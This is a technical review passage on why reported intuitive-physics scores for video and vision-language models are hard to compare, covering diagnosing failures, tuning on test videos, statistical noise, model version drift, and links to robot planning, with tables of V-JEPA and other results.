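Pairs in CausalVQA work differently, because the video stays the same and only the wording of the options changes. They penalise lucky guesses and sensitivity to wording, but they don't detect a model that ignores the video, since it can guess the right answer to both versions from the text.

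### What a wrong answer shows

Suppose a brick stands in a ball's path, a cloth rises to hide the brick, and a model wrongly answers that the ball will come out on the far side. The model may have failed to detect the brick, lost track of it once the cloth was up, kept track of it but still predicted that the ball would get through, or misinterpreted the question. A few extra questions can help separate these explanations.

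| Possible failure | Check |
|---|---|
| Seeing | Ask for a list of the objects, or a box around each one |
| Tracking | Pause the video with the cloth up and ask what is behind it |
| Reasoning | Replace the video with an accurate written description |
| Reading the question | Reword it, and ask an easy question in the same form |

*See, Think, Use* (2026) turns part of this into a standard procedure for questions about images. The procedure tests seeing by asking the model for boxes around objects, and reasoning by using a written description. It also tests whether the model's answer changes when what it sees changes. Across two model families and six datasets, answers generally followed what the model saw, except when an image contradicted a common expectation. Asking the model to locate the objects first fixed this, provided the boxes were right. The exception matters for physics because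 many good tests depend on a scene with an unexpected feature.

Tests that use video should also check timing, because a model that correctly answers "a collision" but points to the wrong moment may have guessed from the wording of the question. *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (Osmanli, Cheng and Gong, 2026) uses 1,560 clips to test whether a model can identify what happened, when and where. It also repeats the test with shuffled and masked frames.

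Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, tried to separate perception from physical reasoning on 2,110 Physion and Physion++ videos. Besides the main question, they gave six models subtests on the moving object, its goal, any hidden or obstructing object, the motion and the spatial relations. GPT-4o did little better on the main question when it passed all the perception subtests (56.0% correct) than when it failed at least one (54.4%). The largest gap was for OpenAI's o1, which scored 60.1% when it passed all the physics subtests and 48.6% when it failed at least one.

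Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that models often get the right answer for the wrong reasons. A simpler explanation is that the models were mostly guessing. Their scores on this yes-or-no task were close to 50%, and a lucky guess is equally likely whether or not the model saw the objects. Testing models that score well above chance would be more informative. The result still shows that a correct answer from a weak model is poor evidence that it saw or understood the scene.

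Another approach is to sort wrong answers by cause. Chow and colleagues asked three models to explain their answers to 500 PhysBench questions, and experts classified the mistakes. Perception errors accounted for 37% of GPT-4o's mistakes and missing knowledge for 34%. However, the explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

More recent models also seem to fail mainly before the reasoning starts. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) labelled 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual reasoning tasks, not limited to physics. Drawing the wrong conclusion from correct facts accounted for at most 6% of them. A common error with images was treating two things that overlap on the screen as lined up in space (15% of image failures). In a physics video, that error could lead a model to mistake one ball passing in front of another for a collision. The cause of a failure depended mostly on the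 task and hardly at all on the model, so the weaknesses found with a benchmark may depend largely on its choice of scenes.

*Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) scores a model's written reasoning. Experts drew a graph of causes and effects for each of more than 3,000 questions, and the score measures how well the reasoning matches the graph. This can reveal a bad explanation behind a right answer, but it can also penalise a model that reasons correctly and leaves out an obvious step.

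### Do words understate what a model represents?

A language model can fail a question even though its internal features contain the answer. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) found evidence of this in open models. Readouts trained on the output of a model's vision component did better on intuitive physics than readouts trained on features from its language component, even when the prompt was detailed. Some of the information seems to get lost, or become harder to use, between the vision and language components.

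Results on MVP point the same way but are harder to interpret. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, an attentive readout on V-JEPA got both videos right in 95.0% of pairs, far above the 40.2% of the best open language model. But the readout was tested only on the intuitive physics questions that reduce to "possible or impossible", and it was trained on labelled examples of that judgement, whereas the language model had to understand a wide range of questions without such training. A linear readout on V-JEPA scored only 47.5%, so much of the attentive readout's score depended on what it learned. If the selected videos include any from the original IntPhys, the faint noise in its impossible videos may also have helped.

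A fairer comparison would keep the questions and the language model the same, and use the same labelled examples to train both a readout on the model's vision component and the model itself to answer in words. If the readout still did much better, the weakness would lie in getting from vision to language. That would matter to a developer trying to fix the model, but people who rely on its written answers would still get wrong ones.

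## Comparing results across benchmarks and papers

In a 2022 survey, Duan and colleagues complained that several groups had tested their systems on bouncing balls, but each with its own version of the scene and often its own measure. For example, one group reported the squared error of its predictions, and another reported accuracy at working out the balls' masses. These figures can't be converted into each other, so a reader couldn't tell which system was better. They asked researchers to settle on one version of each task and one standard measure, preferably an easily understood one such as accuracy.

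Many papers now test on the same public videos, but they use them in different ways. Melnik and colleagues found two PHYRE papers that left out the benchmark's standard score, AUCCESS. One reported only the quality of its video predictions, and the other reported a graph of puzzles solved against attempts. Accuracy scores aren't always comparable either, because "accuracy" can mean pairwise, single-video or whole-scene accuracy, and these have different chance levels.

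### One model on four benchmarks

V-JEPA is a good example because researchers at Meta tested it on four sets of impossible events. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The GRASP and InfLevel scores come from Garrido and colleagues (2025), and the rest come from Bordes and colleagues (2025). A dash means that neither study reported a score.

| System | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
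|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 66 | 62 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | – | – | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | – | – | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | Near chance | Near chance | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.8 | Near chance | Near chance | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | – | – | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People (majority of three) | – | – | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

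V-JEPA appears to have nearly mastered intuitive physics in the first column but to have learned almost none of it in the last two. The model is essentially the same throughout, so the difference must come from the tests and how the researchers ran them.

The benchmarks test different principles, and an overall score averages them, which can hide large differences in ability. Garrido and colleagues reported results by principle for five smaller V-JEPA models. On GRASP, the models averaged 98.1% on support, 74.9% on gravity, 70.7% on permanence, 65.0% on continuity and 62.0% on inertia, but showed no clear gain over untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity or collision. If eight principles counted equally, a system that was perfect on two and guessed on the other six would average 62.5%, the same as a system that scored 62.5% on every principle.

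Scores for a principle with the same name aren't interchangeable across benchmarks either. On object permanence, the same five models averaged 85.7% on IntPhys, 70.7% on GRASP and 72.1% on InfLevel, while untrained networks were near chance on all three. Faint rendering noise in IntPhys probably accounts for some of the difference. It may also explain why V-JEPA 2 scores 11 points below V-JEPA on IntPhys despite training on about ten times as many samples. If IntPhys scores partly reflect sensitivity to noise, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse understanding of physics.

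Bordes and colleagues think that part of the drop on IntPhys 2 comes from objects being hidden for long periods, which requires more memory. Camera movement is a less likely cause, because the predictors also scored close to chance with a fixed camera, and both V-JEPA models did slightly better when the camera moved.

The table also mixes two measures. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 55.6% corresponds to 563 correct answers on 1,012 single videos, whereas V-JEPA 2's 57.5% corresponds to 291 correct choices among 506 pairs. Judging a single video is harder than choosing between two, and the predictors' accuracy fell closer to chance when Bordes and colleagues scored them on single videos. V-JEPA 2's two-point lead over Gemini may therefore come entirely from the difference in measures. People also judged single videos, so the gap between people and the predictors is wider than the table shows.

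### Settings chosen on the test videos

Garrido and colleagues scored each model on each principle using the context length that worked best, which can't be identified without knowing the answers. *Time-JEPA* used one fixed context length on GRASP, where V-JEPA 2.1 scored 50.7%, compared with 66% for V-JEPA in the earlier study.

Tuning may not explain the whole 15-point difference, because the two studies also used different versions of the model. V-JEPA did nearly as well with a fixed context as with a tuned one, which suggests that something else contributed. Running V-JEPA 2.1 with both a fixed and a tuned context would show how much of the difference comes from tuning.

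On IntPhys 2, Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run for each column of results. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 both scored 53.8%, which luck alone could produce, since the best of 12 random guessers on 506 pairs would average about 53.6%. Picking the best run probably raised the models' scores by less than it would for random guessers, but neither score is good evidence of any ability. The held-out score is better to quote because each model ran on that set only once, with the settings that had worked best on the main set.

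The problem is worse on small subsets. Bordes and colleagues also chose the best settings separately for each principle and type of camera, which gives 32 scores for the four predictors. The highest was V-JEPA 2's 75.0% on continuity with a moving camera, from what appears to be 68 pairs. The best of 384 random guessers (12 attempts for each of the 32 scores) would get about 68% on a subset of that size. Luck could therefore explain V-JEPA's 67.6% on permanence with a moving camera, but probably not the 75.0%. That result is worth retesting on new scenes, though a cue unrelated to physics could also have produced it.

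Language models have more settings to tune. Bordes and colleagues tried three prompts and between 10 and 120 frames, and ran each prompt at least twice because the answers sometimes changed even with randomness turned off. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better answering "yes" or "no" than 1 or 0, and Qwen-VL 2.5 couldn't follow the instruction to answer 1 or 0. Most models did worse with more frames. Gemini's software takes only one frame per second, so the researchers lengthened the videos to give it more frames. If they did this by slowing the videos down, objects would have seemed to fall too slowly, which is itself a clue that something is wrong.

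The comparison with people has a similar flaw, because it uses the language models' best run but people's majority vote. Both choices raise the score, but only picking the best run requires the answer key. A majority vote over several runs of one model with one prompt would be closer to how people were scored.

### How much of a difference is noise

V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% on the held-out set, which has 344 videos. For a score $p$ on $n$ independent answers, the 95% margin of error is approximately

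$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The predictors' scores come from comparing pairs, and the set has only 172 pairs, so the margin is about 7.5 points. The true score would then lie between 49% and 64%, so a model that guesses could have got this score. Using $n = 344$ instead would give a margin of about 5 points and a range of 51% to 62%, just above guessing.

Even the 172 pairs may not be independent, because the two pairs in a scene set share the same objects and background. If a model always got both right or both wrong, the test would contain only 86 independent results and the margin of error would be about 10.5 points. The margin can also be smaller than 172 independent pairs would give. A model that always assigns more surprise to one kind of ending gets one pair right and one wrong in every set, so it scores exactly 50% on any sample of sets. A tester can account for both effects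 by repeatedly resampling whole scene sets with replacement and recalculating the score each time.

On the main set, V-JEPA 2 got 291 of 506 pairs right and V-JEPA got 272, a lead of 19. Both models saw the same pairs, so the lead depends only on the pairs where one was right and the other wrong. If there are $d$ such pairs, luck alone can easily produce a lead of up to about $1.96\sqrt{d}$, so a lead of 19 is convincing only if $d$ is below about 94. Two random guessers would disagree on about 253 pairs. Models this close to chance probably disagree on more than 94, so the lead is weak evidence that V-JEPA 2 is better, even before allowing for the choice of settings.

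Different groups can also get different scores on the same test. Su and colleagues ran what seems to be the same V-JEPA 2 model on the same 506 pairs and got 52% instead of 57.5%. The choice of test videos can't explain this difference of roughly 28 pairs, because the videos were the same.

The difference must come from how the two groups ran the test. Both chose the context length that gave the best accuracy, but Bordes and colleagues seem to have searched a wider range of settings. Small differences in how the software samples frames could also have reversed many of these close results. In Su and colleagues' tests, a smaller V-JEPA model trained on only 128 hours of video scored 54%, ahead of V-JEPA 2.

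### Newer scores on IntPhys 2

Published scores from June 2026 look much higher. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, for example, VideoMAE reached a whole-scene accuracy of 73.9% with an attentive readout.

The study trained its readouts on 151 labelled scene sets from IntPhys 2 and tested them on 51 others. The readouts had therefore seen many impossible videos of the same kinds before the test, whereas a surprise test involves no such training. The study warns against comparing its scores with published ones. The scores are also imprecise. VideoMAE's lead over V-JEPA 2 is four scene sets, and V-JEPA 2's score had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three training runs of the readout.

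The linear readouts that Esmati and colleagues tested were also trained on labelled videos, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the table either. The 93.3% figure from GEOPHYS is too doubtful to use.

The language models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score much higher. The best place to look for newer results is the benchmark's public leaderboard, which scores models only on the held-out set, making its results easier to compare.

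### When the model or the test changes

A company can change a model without renaming it. Rädsch and colleagues scored OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 on the original Physics-IQ benchmark on three dates, using the same prompts each time.

| Date of the test | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|
| October 2025 (one run) | 42.8 |
| December 2025 | 13.5 |
| April 2026 (average of four runs) | 12.7 |

Scores in April varied by only about 0.8 points from run to run, so chance can't explain a fall of 30 points. The researchers ran the extra tests to check their low April score, but they don't identify the cause of the fall. The model, its default settings or the way the service processes prompts may have changed. Sora 2 came last among the six generators in the audit's original ranking, but its October score would have put it first.

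Testers who use a commercial model should therefore record the date, the exact version and all the settings. They should also keep the generated videos so that others can rescore them if the benchmark changes. An old score for a commercial model, copied into a new paper, may describe a product that no longer exists. Rerunning one or two of the older models is an easy way to check whether copied scores still hold.

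A benchmark can also become a different test for a model if its videos end up in the training data. Bordes and colleagues kept IntPhys 2 small partly to limit this, and they intended the held-out set to detect it. A model that had learned the public answers should do much better on the main set than on the held-out one. Only a large gap would be convincing, because people also did worse on the held-out set (92.4%, against 95.5% on the hard part of the main set), and choosing the best of a dozen runs inflates the main score. On the 256 or so hard pairs, the best of 12 random guessers would score about 55%, so a model that had seen none of the videos in advance could still score five points lower on the held-out set.

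Leaked test videos can raise or lower a model's score. Training on the videos with their answers will raise the score of a language model or a readout. A predictor trained without labels on all four videos of a scene set has had as many impossible events as possible ones in its training data, so its surprise may be similar for both, which would move its score towards 50%.

### Do benchmarks rank models the same way?

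Absolute scores may be hard to compare, but the ranking of models could still be reliable. The best evidence on this comes from studies that test the same models on two benchmarks in the same way.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* tested six models on IntPhys 2 and on questions from MVP. With attentive readouts, 10 of the 15 pairs of models ranked in the same order on both benchmarks and four in the opposite order, with one tie. The LTX-Video generator came last on both. VideoMAE came first on IntPhys 2, but all three V-JEPA models beat it on MVP.

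Of the 4,943 MVP video pairs in that study, 2,729 came from InfLevel, 2,042 from GRASP and only 172 from IntPhys, so the IntPhys noise can have helped very little. The readout on V-JEPA still scored about 30 points higher than V-JEPA's surprise did on InfLevel and GRASP, although the surprise scores used an easier measure with a higher chance level. With the attentive readouts, the best and worst models on MVP were only 12 points apart.

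Other studies also find that the order of models changes with the test:

- Among the video generators that Esmati and colleagues tested, WAN did best on IntPhys and InfLevel, but LTX did best on IntPhys 2.
- In Sun and colleagues' test of physical quantities, GPT-5.5 had the highest answer score on questions built around measurements from the video, while Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest on questions that required looking things up.
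- In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, whole-picture and localised scoring put two V-JEPA models in opposite orders on continuity.

Large gaps between models seem to be more consistent across benchmarks than small ones. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* ranked Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax-H3 first and second of eight generators, and in PhysQ2QBench the same two averaged well above the six open models. It is reasonable to take a large lead on several benchmarks seriously, especially if the benchmarks use different videos and methods, but a lead of a few points on one benchmark is a poor reason to choose a model.

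### Do scores predict success in robotics or planning?

Many researchers justify these benchmarks by saying that robots need intuitive physics. Showing that a benchmark measures something useful for robots would require testing many models on both the benchmark and a set of robot tasks, then checking whether the models with higher benchmark scores also did better on the tasks.

The nearest evidence, from *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), is weaker. The paper introduces a small latent model, with 15 million parameters, that predicts what follows from an image and an action. To plan, the model starts from random action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and repeatedly refines those that end closest to a picture of the goal. It then carries out the first few actions and plans again. The tests were simulated tasks such as pushing a block into position and moving a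 cube with a robot arm. On the block task, the model's success rate was 18% higher than that of PLDM, the most similar earlier method.

The same model also detected physically implausible events in a surprise test. This shows that one model can both plan and detect such events, but not that models with better surprise scores plan better. Comparing the two scores across ten models would be a start, although with so few the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level.

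*Time-JEPA* gave V-JEPA 2.1 extra training on videos paired with physical measurements, such as a car's speed or the position of a robot's joints. Its $R^2$ for estimating a robot's state from video was then 0.73, compared with 0.42 for a version trained on the same extra videos without the measurements. The paper also reports gains on GRASP and Physion, so one change in training improved both kinds of score. However, estimating a robot's state is a different task from controlling the robot, and the $R^2$ was only 0.09 on video from a fisheye camera that the model hadn't trained on.

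A model's score on these benchmarks is probably only loosely linked to how well a robot can plan with it. Most of the benchmarks include no actions, whereas a planner has to predict the effects of its own actions. A planner that observes the scene again every few steps can also correct errors that would ruin a long prediction. Melnik and colleagues also point out that robotics benchmarks often depend more on other skills, such as control and navigation. Until someone tests the link directly, a developer choosing a model for a robot would do better to test it on the robot's own tasks.

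### A checklist for two reported scores

Before comparing two scores, it is worth asking:

1. Did the same model produce both, or at least versions whose size, date and settings are known?
2. Did both tests use the same videos, including the same part and the same version of the benchmark?
3. Did the answers come from the same procedure, whether surprise, a trained readout or a question?
4. Is the measure the same, and what would guessing score on it?
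5. How many settings did the testers try, and on which videos did they choose between them?
6. Is the gap larger than the noise, counting pairs or scene sets where those are what the test scores?
7. If one of the scores is for people, did they see the same material and answer in the same way?

Two published results for V-JEPA 2 illustrate these questions. Bordes and colleagues reported 57.5% on IntPhys 2 in 2025, and *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* reported 66.0% in 2026. Although the model and benchmark names match, the first six questions need answers before the 8.5-point difference can be treated as a gain. The seventh doesn't apply here.

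| Question | 57.5% | 66.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V-JEPA 2, "huge" size | A larger V-JEPA 2 |
| Videos | All 506 pairs in the main set | 51 scene sets from the main set |
| Procedure | Surprise, with no extra training | Readout trained on 151 other scene sets |
| Measure and chance level | Pairwise accuracy, 50% | Whole-scene accuracy, 16.7% |
| Choice of settings | Best of about a dozen runs on the same videos | Best of four layers, averaged over three training runs |
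| Margin of error | About 4 points | About 13 points |

The two scores differ on every line, so the 8.5-point gap between them doesn't show which method is better. It isn't clear which result is more impressive, because the second had a much lower chance level but also used labelled examples. A fair comparison would use the larger model and the same 51 scene sets for both methods, and report whole-scene accuracy for each. The 2026 study published its code and saved results, so someone could do this without training the readouts from scratch if the saved results include the score for each video.
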